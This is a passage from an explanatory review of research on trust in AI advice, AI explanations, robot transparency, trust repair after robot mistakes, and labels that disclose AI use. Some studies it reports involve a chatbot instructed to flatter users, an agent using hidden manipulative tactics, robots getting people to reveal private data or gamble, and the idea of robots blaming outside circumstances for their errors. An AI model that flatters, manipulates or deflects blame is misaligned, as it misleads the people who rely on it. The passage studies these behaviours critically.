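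They therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), a test of logical reasoning. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or written reasons. Some of the explanations came from human experts.

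People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone in every condition, but explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the AI's answer and its confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In an adaptive design, the system also explained an alternative answer when its confidence was low. Some evidence suggested that this made people's agreement with the AI more appropriate, but it did not significantly improve final accuracy.

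Explanations may also distract people from errors they would otherwise have noticed. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict property prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see how the model worked were less able to spot and correct its large mistakes, and the researchers suspected that they were overloaded with information. Bansal and colleagues, drawing on this work, report average errors of $331,000 for people alone, $200,000 for the model alone and $232,000 for people using the model.

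These experiments used older systems whose explanations were often crude. Newer language models write fluent explanations, which could be more informative or merely more persuasive. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* by asking 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars in Germany were reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generated the advice and the reasons for it. Each participant judged 16 cars, chosen so that the advice was right for 75% of them, according to three car experts.

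Explanations raised the share of right advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they rejected went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a fall that could be due to chance. The gap between accepting right and wrong advice therefore grew only from about 10 points to about 12, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that it had grown at all. Total accuracy still rose, and the rates account for the size of the gain:

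0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 2.9 percentage points

The researchers had predicted the improvement, and it was statistically significant. But with an AI that was right only half the time, the same shifts would have added little more than one point. Average scores ranged from 61.8% to 66.9% across the groups, while the AI alone would have scored 75%.

Some participants in the same experiment also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the car's specifications alone. When the two conclusions agreed, seeing them made people more likely to follow the AI's advice. When they conflicted, seeing them made no difference to decisions, although the researchers had expected it to make people wary. Agreement was no reason for confidence, because the experiment was designed so that the AI was right equally often in both situations. Overall, people who saw the separate conclusions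 accepted more right advice (up from 69.8% to 74.7%) and rejected less wrong advice (down from 41.9% to 35.8%). At 50% AI accuracy, those shifts would have lowered their scores slightly.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied why people give up a right answer for an AI's wrong one. Their 200 participants sorted items by price with an AI's help, with or without a feature-based explanation. People who found the AI more transparent gave up right answers less often. But they also trusted the AI's competence more and held it more responsible for the decision, and both were associated with giving up right answers more often. The researchers found no comparable pattern when the AI was right and the person was wrong.

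The explanation therefore seems to both help and harm the same person. Still, the researchers randomised only the explanations, as in the experiment by Truss and colleagues, and some people may have both relied on the AI and judged it competent because they were unsure of the task.

### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain by checking, so overreliance need not come from gullibility.

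Suppose a right answer earns a participant 10 pence and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting every answer earns 8 pence on average, and checking every answer perfectly earns 10, so checking is worthwhile only if the participant would do it for less than 2 pence. An explanation helps if it makes checking easy enough to be worth that gain. A line drawn through a maze helps because anyone can follow it and see whether it reaches the exit without hitting a wall. A long paragraph about a short text is a poor explanation, since reading it takes about as much effort as answering the question unaided. The calculation also implies that people will check less as systems improve, because checking an AI that is right 95% of the time gains only half a penny per answer.

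Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI in five experiments, in which 731 people looked for the exits of mazes with a simulated AI. When the mazes were easy, people accepted wrong answers as often with explanations as without them. When the mazes were harder, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance more, and so did higher pay for right answers. The results suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. However, mazes suit this theory unusually well because anyone can verify a path through one, whereas a loan officer cannot verify that an applicant will repay.

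*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people often skip the explanation altogether. Participants predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out, then saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and answered again. In 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on this second stage. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to test attention, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed the instruction.

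The 87% figure exaggerates how careless people were. The researchers concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well, and it appeared only where the AI agreed with the participant's own first answer, which gave people little reason to read on. Across all cases, people spent roughly half as long on the second answer when the AI agreed with them, saving their effort for disagreements as the cost-benefit account predicts. The 283 people in the analysis also improved, from 65.5% right before they saw the suggestion to 72.3% afterwards, but that was only about the same as the AI's 73%.

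People who save effort by reading an explanation only when the AI contradicts them will not notice errors they share with the AI.

### When explanations did help people catch errors

The strongest recent evidence that people can tell good AI advice from bad comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5 that were right for six of the ten. Twenty participants saw only the AI's answers, and another twenty also saw the AI's written reasons.

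With the reasons, people were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% without them and 60% for the AI alone. The reasons helped people tell good advice from bad. People agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers, up from 62.5%, and they rejected 47.5% of its wrong answers and found the right one, up from 27.5%. Another group that read reasons written by human experts was right only 55.5% of the time, so the gain did not come simply from having reasons.

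This result conflicts with that of Bansal and colleagues, who also used LSAT questions but found no significant gain from explanations. ChatGPT-5 may write clearer arguments than earlier systems. An LSAT question also contains everything a reader needs to test an argument, so checking is easy. But the groups in the ChatGPT-5 study were small, and the paper reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for the correction of errors, which suggests that one set was copied by mistake. The gain in accuracy is large enough to take seriously, but other researchers should repeat the experiment before designers rely on it.

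The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people choose the shape that completes a grid. In one experiment, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and then its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, while their confidence changed little. After the explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not (48.8%). In a second experiment with 100 people, participants who read a language model's reasons agreed with 84.2% of its right answers and corrected 16.2% of its wrong ones. Participants who instead saw the AI's estimated probability for each option corrected 37.5%, though the differences between groups could be due to chance.

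Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best form of help depends on the task. This is plausible because a reader has to match a paragraph about shapes to the picture piece by piece. But they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT questions, so the quality of the writing may also have mattered.

In a more practical test, *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people accepted or rejected eight loan applications with various kinds of support. Feature attributions did not make people more accurate than other kinds of AI support. Counterfactuals raised accuracy, although participants found them harder to understand. People who saw counterfactuals relied on the AI more when it was right, and with less mental effort. This improves one side of the table in the worked example, accepting correct advice,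 but does not show whether counterfactuals also help people reject wrong advice.

An explanation could also describe the AI's doubts instead of defending its answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment that compared both kinds of explanation with a number showing the AI's certainty. Participants found the written explanations helpful particularly when the AI was right or highly confident, which is when people least need a warning.

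### Learning whether the advice was right

People can hardly learn which explanations to distrust if they never find out which answers were wrong, and in most experiments they don't find out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Participants in the typical study judged 30 cases in one session, without practice and without being told the correct answer after each case. Only ten studies gave this outcome feedback.

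When participants had explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they had both, the estimate was positive, but its interval included zero (g = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). The two estimates differed by 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn to check them against outcomes.

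The evidence that explanations help when people also get feedback is thin. None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so the link is only a correlation, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. Just four studies combined feedback with explanations, and in one of them, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations still led people to accept wrong answers. The positive estimate of 0.30 also compares people using AI with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, rather than with people who saw the same advice unexplained. In Bansal and colleagues' study, where the AI was matched to human ability, participants using it beat both even without explanations, so the positive estimate may not reflect the explanations. The direction of the results held each time Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies, but such adjustment is limited with only four studies.

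Feedback can also teach people how often an AI is right and, separately, how to recognise when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong? (2026)*, people who received the correct answers matched their reliance to a language model's accuracy within a few rounds. The woman in the worked example could learn from such feedback that she should accept everything, which would take her from 70 to 80. To reach 86, she would have to learn to recognise when the AI is wrong. Even learning how often an AI is right depends on prompt feedback, and people who take its advice on money, diet or a career may wait years to find out whether it was any good.

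## Robots that show and explain what they are doing

People working beside a robot usually see within seconds that it has dropped a part or taken a wrong turn, unlike people who take financial advice from a program. But they also have less time to think, and can't study a chart while a robot arm is moving towards them. A transparent robot therefore needs signals that they can understand while it moves.

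### What, why and what next

Some roboticists have defined transparency as the opposite of unpredictability, and others as giving explanations. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025) draw on these definitions in *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* to name three qualities. Legibility is how easily people can tell what a robot is doing, explainability is whether they can find out why, and predictability is whether they can tell what it will do next.

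A robot carrying medicines through a hospital might stop in a corridor. If it turns its head towards the lift doors, a nurse can see that it is waiting for the lift, which makes it legible. If it announces that the last lift was full, she also knows why it is still there. Lights that flash on its left side before it turns left make its next move predictable. A robot's movement can also be a signal. People can tell sooner which of two cups an arm will pick up if it swings out early towards that cup than if it takes the shortest path.

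A robot can have one of these qualities without the others. The nurse may know from experience that the robot always turns left at the pharmacy but not know why. All three qualities also differ from what the British group meant in 2010 when it wrote that a robot's machine nature should be transparent, because a robot can obviously be a machine and still confuse the people around it.

### Robots in pictures and videos

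In their first experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues showed 322 people a picture scenario in which a robot heads for a charging station. The scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of low or high legibility, explainability and predictability. Each participant saw one version and rated the robot.

Making the robot more explainable, legible or predictable increased people's acceptance of it and their trust in its performance. Explainability and legibility also increased moral trust, which covers qualities such as being ethical, but predictability had no significant effect on it. None of the three significantly changed people's anxiety about the robot, the experiment's closest measure of perceived risk.

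Explanations did most to make the robot seem transparent. They accounted for about 18% of the variation in perceived transparency that the other factors did not explain, compared with 8% for predictability and 3% for legibility. Explanations also did more than the predictability cues to make the robot seem predictable. People who know why a robot is moving may feel they also know what it will do next. The experiment used still pictures, which convey glances, flashing lights and movements poorly, so it may understate the effect of those signals.

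The second experiment used videos of Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot with a screen on its chest. Each of the 901 participants, who answered in English, German or Italian, saw either a version in which all three qualities were low or one in which all three were high. Those who saw the more transparent robot trusted its performance more (d = 0.73), accepted it more (0.44), had more moral trust in it (0.38) and were somewhat less anxious (−0.30).

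The two results for anxiety may be compatible. The second experiment changed all three qualities at once and had almost three times as many participants. Each comparison in the first experiment had roughly 160 people in each of two groups, and a comparison of that size would miss a true effect of 0.30 about one time in four. Changing one quality also probably has a smaller effect than changing all three. The best estimate is that a more transparent robot makes people slightly less anxious, at least on video. Italian speakers trusted the robot's performance far more than German speakers did (d = 0.96), a larger difference than the one transparency made.

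Angelopoulos and colleagues ran these experiments mainly to build a questionnaire, the Transparency Of RObots Scale (TOROS). They started with 64 statements and kept 26. Ten concern illegibility, such as "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me", seven explanations and nine predictability. Earlier researchers had mostly written their own questions, which made their results hard to compare. However, speakers of the three languages seem to have used some statements differently, so equal scores from a German and an English sample may not mean the same thing.

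The scale also measures how transparent a robot seems to people but doesn't test what they know about it. The more transparent Pepper scored far higher on it (d = 1.99), and the difference was even larger on the statements about explanations (d = 2.91). Differences that large show that people noticed the robot explaining itself, but they could still have misunderstood the explanation.

A Swedish experiment did check what people had understood. In *A case study in designing trustworthy interactions*, Zhong, Fraile and colleagues (2023) showed 147 mothers a video in which Pepper screens a pregnant woman, played by an actress, for depression. In the more transparent versions, Pepper says which data it uses and tells the woman that she scored 13 out of 30 on a questionnaire and that mothers who score 10 or more usually see a doctor. Its screen shows a SHAP chart, the kind of bar chart that the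 refused loan applicant might receive. In the other versions, Pepper gives its conclusion with little detail and its screen shows a cartoon of the stages of pregnancy. In every version, the woman turns down the appointment that Pepper recommends.

Mothers who saw a more transparent version were less likely to agree with the woman's refusal (d = 0.46), and more of them said it was clear how the robot had reached its recommendation. But they knew little more about how it had done so. Pepper had told them that it used the woman's tone of voice, but only 28 of the 75 mothers who saw a transparent version mentioned this when asked what the robot had used for its prediction, compared with 2 of the other 72. The questionnaire that the woman fills in during the video was mentioned by 48 of the 75 and 51 of the 72, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

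Some participants may have known more than they wrote, because the question was open-ended. The gains in persuasion and clarity are also tentative, because they come from an exploratory analysis and neither held up clearly in the planned comparison of all four versions. Even so, they resemble the result of the experiment by Truss and colleagues, in which a text made people feel that they understood a chart. Pepper's advice was sensible in this story, so it did no harm that mothers found it persuasive, but a chart and a few numbers might make a wrong recommendation just as persuasive.

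### When a robot leaves the agreed route

Explanations should matter most when a robot does something unexpected. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, tested this with 82 people, mostly students, on a simulated military mission. Each participant followed a four-legged robot through a computer-generated landscape to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies, counting possible bombs on the way. In a training mission the robot took the planned route over a bridge. In the main mission it suddenly left that route.

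The robot gave half the participants spoken updates throughout, and at the turn it announced, "A faster alternative route has been detected, because the river had dried up." For the other half, it turned without speaking. Some participants in each half then learned that the shortcut had got them there two minutes early. The rest learned that the riverbed had turned to quicksand and the mission had failed.

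The researchers stopped the mission four times to ask participants to rate the robot's ability, goodwill and honesty on a seven-point scale. The silent turn lowered these ratings, while the explained turn left them stable. Right after the turn, the robot that explained itself scored 1.2 points higher than the silent one. The gap was 1.0 points shortly before participants learned the outcome and 0.8 points afterwards. Updates had made no difference during training, when the robot did what everyone expected, so the sound of a voice probably wasn't enough to raise trust. The researchers acknowledge, however, that only one of the two robots spoke.

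The mission's outcome affected trust more than the robot's explanation did. People whose mission had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher at the end than people whose mission had failed. This fits a meta-analysis of 69 studies, summarised in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), in which a robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust. Kox and colleagues had expected the explanation to reduce the loss of trust after a failure, but trust fell by about as much whether or not the robot had explained its turn. They could not detect a difference in final trust between the robot that explained itself and failed and the silent one that succeeded.

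For participants whose mission failed, the robot's explanation was wrong because the river had not fully dried up. They could not have known this, and until the end they trusted the robot about as much as participants whose shortcut worked. The explanation protected trust in a bad decision as well as in a good one. Participants whose mission failed then trusted the robot less, with good reason, because it had led them into quicksand.

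Nor did the experiment measure reliance. Participants had to stay close to the robot wherever it went, so nobody could refuse to follow it.

### What signals cost the person in charge

In Kox and colleagues' study, people who heard the robot's updates did not report a heavier workload than those who heard none, and they counted the bombs as accurately. But the robot gave only four short messages in each mission. A robot that explained every movement would save a person no effort, because they would have to follow everything it did.

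Other studies disagree about workload. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* describes how transparency can reduce or increase it. A robot that reports why it has stopped on a road spares the person from guessing, while long explanations and complicated animations take effort to process.

People who oversee drones, vehicles or industrial plants have the most to gain from good signals, and researchers often design displays for them around a three-level model. The levels roughly match what, why and what next. The first shows the machine's goals, intentions and proposed action, and the second adds the reasons. The third adds what will probably happen if the operator accepts the proposal and how uncertain that prediction is, so unlike a flashing light, it also shows that the machine may be wrong.

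*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 controlled experiments on how transparency affects workload, performance and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening around her and what is likely to happen next. Overall the results favoured transparency, but they varied with the task, the kind of machine and the design of the display.

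*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* summarises research on whether operators accept good advice and reject bad advice. Transparency usually made them better at this and, in most studies, did not slow them down. Some studies found no benefit, and in one study, operators became less accurate because they agreed with the machine too readily.

These results are better than those for explanations in the previous section's studies of hotel reviews, used cars and house prices. The third level may account for part of the difference. An operator who sees a drone's predicted course on a map can easily check it against the terrain, and can look harder when the stated uncertainty is high. Operators in these experiments may also have practised with their displays, while people who judge used cars online get only a few minutes.

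### Apologies, explanations and promises

Trust repair is a robot's attempt to win back trust after a mistake. Researchers usually compare four strategies: apologising, explaining what happened, promising to do better and denying responsibility.

Robots can also disappoint people without making a mistake. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people each played a firefighting game with a robot partner for about 20 minutes. Halfway through, the player needed the robot's help with a fire, but it declined for 30 seconds. Half the players read only "I'm busy," while the others read that the robot first had to help someone leave the building.

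The explanation did little to limit the initial loss of trust. On a scale of 1 to 10, average trust fell from 7.95 to 4.74 among players who received it and from 8.11 to 4.26 among those who did not. As the robot went back to helping, trust recovered to 7.89 by the end among players who had received the explanation, but only to 6.21 among the others.

A longer trust questionnaire, given before and after the game, gives less support. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the reason and by 5.79 points with it. Webb and colleagues stress that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two falls were almost the same size. Each group also had only 19 people. "I'm busy" is a curt reply to someone in a fire, so some of the gain may come from politeness.

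After a robot fails, an apology seems to do as much as a detailed account of the failure. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people assemble six puzzles with TIAGo, a one-armed robot, taking turns to put pieces on a table. In three of the puzzles the robot failed by design, by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place or closing its gripper too loosely to pick the piece up. It then either carried on without acknowledging the failure, said that "something might have gone wrong" and apologised, or named the fault, apologised and corrected any missing or misplaced piece.

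Trust started at 6.66 out of 7 and fell to 5.69 after the first failure. When the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the problem than if it carried on. Naming and correcting the fault did not detectably raise trust more than a vague apology did. After a freeze, none of the responses made a detectable difference, perhaps because the robot had already recovered by itself, so people had nothing to fix.

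Tabatabaei and colleagues also describe earlier work in which specific explanations restored more trust than general ones. The results may differ because people at the puzzle table could see for themselves that the piece was missing, so a sentence about the gripper added little. An experiment with 54 people could also easily miss a modest advantage for the full explanation. The earlier work suggests that an explanation works better with an apology.

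The gain in trust was partly deserved. The researchers asked how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot seemed, and a robot that can detect its own errors is more competent than one that can't. But the vague apology, which left the person to fix the error, raised trust almost as much.

Robots' attempts to repair broken trust have small benefits across studies. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan pooled 22 experiments, with 3,763 participants, that compared making such an attempt with making none. Apologies and explanations worked best. But in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025), an article on the university's news site, Esterwood said the overall effect was "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

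Attempts to repair trust also lose their effect after repeated mistakes. In an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, described in Safety+Health's *‘Three strikes’*, 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and tried to repair trust after each. By the end, none of its apologies, explanations, promises or denials had fully restored trust. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that neither the robot's perceived ability nor its perceived integrity recovered completely. In the puzzle experiment, ratings after the third failure were about the same as after the first, so trust did not keep falling but remained below its starting level.

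Promises are the riskiest strategy. In one experiment that Tabatabaei and colleagues cite, a promise to improve raised trust more than a simple explanation did. But in *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study, people lost more trust in a robot that broke a promise than in one that gave a general apology. Designers should therefore let a robot promise only improvements that engineers have already made.

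The findings on denial are harder to reconcile. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) reports that justifying a mistake, promising to do better and denying the mistake all helped to repair trust. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. Webb and colleagues describe a navigation experiment in which the most effective explanation blamed outside circumstances and the least effective blamed the robot's integrity. If that result holds, a maker who wants only to maximise trust has a reason to program robots to blame outside circumstances for their mistakes.

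People seem to recognise that a robot's apology is not evidence that it will succeed next time. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a robot made a successful delivery and fell to 57.0 after it failed. An apology with matching expressions made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. The more pessimistic participants cared most about seeing the robot correct its mistake. These people were calibrating their trust sensibly, although the apology fell short by the usual standard of trust repair.

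It is uncertain how long any repaired trust lasts. Webb and colleagues saw trust recover within a 20-minute game, and the puzzle session took about half an hour. Neither team retested its participants on a later day.

### What people do around physical robots

Much of this evidence comes from people who never met a robot. Angelopoulos and colleagues used pictures and videos, Zhong and colleagues a video, and Kox and colleagues and Webb and colleagues computer simulations. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) criticise the field for relying on tightly scripted scenarios, often in online video, which limits what researchers can learn about trust in natural settings. Video did let the Uppsala team reach many mothers without exposing depressed patients to an untested machine, and Zhong and colleagues cite early work in which live and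 online trials agreed well. But people watching a video can only give an opinion, whereas people facing a physical robot have to respond if it hands them something, blocks their way or leads them somewhere.

How people behave towards a robot can contradict what they say about it. In the experiment on voice and repair, people playing a game with a robot trusted it more when it had a modern synthetic voice than when it had its default voice, but they said the opposite in questionnaires. Relying on the questionnaires alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about behaviour.

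The best-known case is a staged fire alarm that Paul Robinette and colleagues reported in 2016. Participants first followed a robot to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. Then artificial smoke filled the corridor and an alarm went off. All 26 followed the robot instead of the emergency exit signs, including those who had watched it fail minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the way they had come in.

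This was overreliance, but it is less certain that it was overtrust, which Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues describe in *Overtrusting robots* as expecting more of a robot than it can do. Some participants may have suspected that the alarm was part of the experiment and that the university would not lead them into a real fire. Others may have thought that someone had put the robot there for emergencies and that guiding visitors to a meeting was a different job. People also have little time to weigh a robot's record amid smoke and noise.

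Aroyo and colleagues describe other experiments that support the same conclusion, although none repeats the fire alarm scenario. Maha Salem and colleagues had a robot behave erratically and then make odd requests, including some to damage property or give away private information. Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and trustworthy but carried out most of its requests anyway. In an experiment by Aroyo's own team, a robot got people to reveal sensitive personal information and gamble money. Another team tested whether people would let a robot into a building it had no permission to enter.

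Salem's result casts doubt on the idea that signals and explanations make people safer around robots. Her participants had already noticed that the robot was faulty and trusted it less, yet they were no less willing to obey it. They may have felt that refusing would be rude or would spoil the experiment, and a clearer account of the robot's faults would not have removed that pressure. A stop button within reach, or an experimenter who said plainly that refusing was allowed, might have helped more.

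## Telling people that AI was used, and warning them about it

The notice "ChatGPT drafted this letter" doesn't explain anything in the letter, and a warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't show where they are. Neither is an endorsement of the system, as a seal is. Lawmakers still expect a lot from such notices. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan note in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026) that China has required labels on AI-generated text, sound and pictures since September 2025, and that the European Union's AI Act also contains labelling rules.

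### Owning up to AI at work

The best-known experiments on disclosure measure trust in people who admit to using AI, not trust in the AI itself. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 such experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and disclosing AI use lowered trust in all of them. The university's summary, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), reports that students had 16% less trust in a professor who used AI for grading, investors had 18% less trust in firms whose advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients had 20% less trust in graphic designers who disclosed it. Gentler wording did not prevent the loss of trust, even when the notice said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed the output. Trust also fell among people who used AI often.

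In a smaller follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026), 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a notice dismissing a colleague. Some saw that the managing director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it (d = 0.46). With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.87, so the true effect could be tiny or large, although a second experiment with the same design found the same pattern. Most people also expect a manager to give a dismissal personal attention, so using ChatGPT for a stock list would probably offend fewer of them.

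Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to reduced legitimacy, the perception that someone is acting properly for their role. They propose that people first notice that using AI is unusual, then doubt the person's commitment and authenticity, and so trust them less. Participants' ratings in the warehouse experiment fit that sequence. But Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that they cannot establish the order of the later steps, because they randomised only the disclosure, just as Truss and colleagues randomised only the text.

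They also asked 130 people about an acquaintance who admits to screening job applicants with ChatGPT. Fifty-four had no concerns about whether this was socially appropriate, and the researchers analysed only the other 76 people's answers. They had prompted these 76 with a definition of each part of legitimacy, and they used ChatGPT to score the answers. The interviews therefore show how people who object express their objections, but are weak evidence of how common objections are.

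The people who saw the loading symbol presumably assumed that the director had written the notice himself. A director who kept quiet would avoid the loss of trust only until somebody found out, and Schilke says that trust falls furthest when a third party exposes the use of AI. Whether disclosure preserves more trust than silence therefore depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that admitting to AI use lowers clients' trust in a designer by 20%, and that exposure would lower it by 40% (an invented figure). Silence then loses her less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one in two. Schilke and Reimann similarly argue that a disclosure rule without strong enforcement would mainly burden the people who obey it.

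Companies also have to decide whether to disclose their own AI failures, but no study seems to have measured how publishing AI incidents in 2026 affected trust in those companies.

### Where the penalty appears and where it doesn't

More than one research team has found this penalty. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI model had written it or helped write it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study by Rae in which a label didn't change how far people trusted the quality of a text, but did lead them to think its author less qualified and less hard-working. That fits the idea that readers doubt the author's commitment.

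In other studies, the effect of disclosure depended on the setting or the amount of detail. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) lists penalties for disclosing AI use in news, but both positive and negative effects in advertising. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 people news articles with no disclosure, one line about AI use or a detailed account of it. Only the detailed account lowered trust and subscriptions.

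Disclosure can even help in research papers. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) summarises an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers of abstracts without a disclosure speculated about who or what had written them. A disclosure ended the speculation and made the abstracts seem more trustworthy, although readers still rated abstracts written entirely by a language model least trustworthy. These readers were suspicious when there was no disclosure, whereas nothing in the warehouse story gave anyone a reason to suspect the loading symbol.

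An older experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, described in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), suggests that trust also depends on what people assume about the other profiles they see. People read identical Airbnb host profiles, and believing that AI had written one lowered their trust only if they thought the profiles were a mix of human and AI writing. If the loss of trust depends on this contrast, it may shrink once readers assume that nearly everyone uses AI.

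Readers may also overlook or forget a label. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), 2,870 UK adults saw the same article with a news agency photograph or a similar AI image, with or without a credit or label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little on average, and participants remembered poorly where the picture came from.

### Warnings on a flattering chatbot

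Some proposed laws would require chatbots to carry a notice or warning. One danger they address is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are in the wrong. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such notices in a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people, who each discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot. The chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

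One group saw no banner above the chat, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third group saw a flattery warning, which said the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. A fourth saw a harm warning, which also said that this had been shown to damage relationships and well-being. After eight turns of conversation, participants rated the chatbot, judged whether they had been in the right and said whether they meant to make amends. The table gives each group's difference (d) from the group without a banner.

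| Outcome | Plain AI notice | Flattery warning | Harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in having been right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

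The plain notice had no measurable effect, probably because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Both warnings lowered trust slightly, but neither reliably changed what people thought of their own behaviour or what they intended to do about it. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change perceptions of the chatbot without reducing its influence.

Their data support a weaker conclusion. The warnings reduced people's belief in having been right by almost as much as they reduced trust in the chatbot's performance, although the reductions in belief could be due to chance. The researchers had planned to count the influence as unchanged only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15. For belief in having been right, neither warning met that standard, since the intervals extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20. For making amends, the harm warning met it, but the flattery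 warning did not, with an interval reaching 0.17. But even an improvement of 0.20 would be small. All four groups talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how much influence it had to begin with. Earlier experiments that included a less flattering chatbot found that flattery made people less willing to repair a conflict.

Research on political messages shows more clearly that people can recognise AI's involvement and still be persuaded. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) labelled messages about public policy as written by AI or by a human expert for some of their 1,601 American participants. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* that most people believed the labels, but the messages shifted opinions by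 almost 10 percentage points whatever the label. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the quality of an argument, such as one for paying student athletes, doesn't depend on who wrote it.

More specific disclosures can reduce an AI agent's influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that shows people the manipulative tactics an agent is using on them. People who saw these disclosures changed their beliefs less than those who did not, and had much less trust in the agent's good intentions (3.51 against 5.02, d = −0.84). Even after the researchers told both groups about the agent's hidden incentive, the group that had seen no disclosures rated its advice more highly, so telling people afterwards did not undo the agent's influence.

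Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that general warnings fail because people believe a danger applies to others and not to themselves. That would help explain why the two experiments differed, since a disclosure about the agent's own manipulation is harder to dismiss than a banner about what a chatbot "may" do. But the experiments also differed in the kind of influence, and someone who has just been told that she behaved well in a quarrel has more reason to keep believing it.

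### Labels on news and pictures

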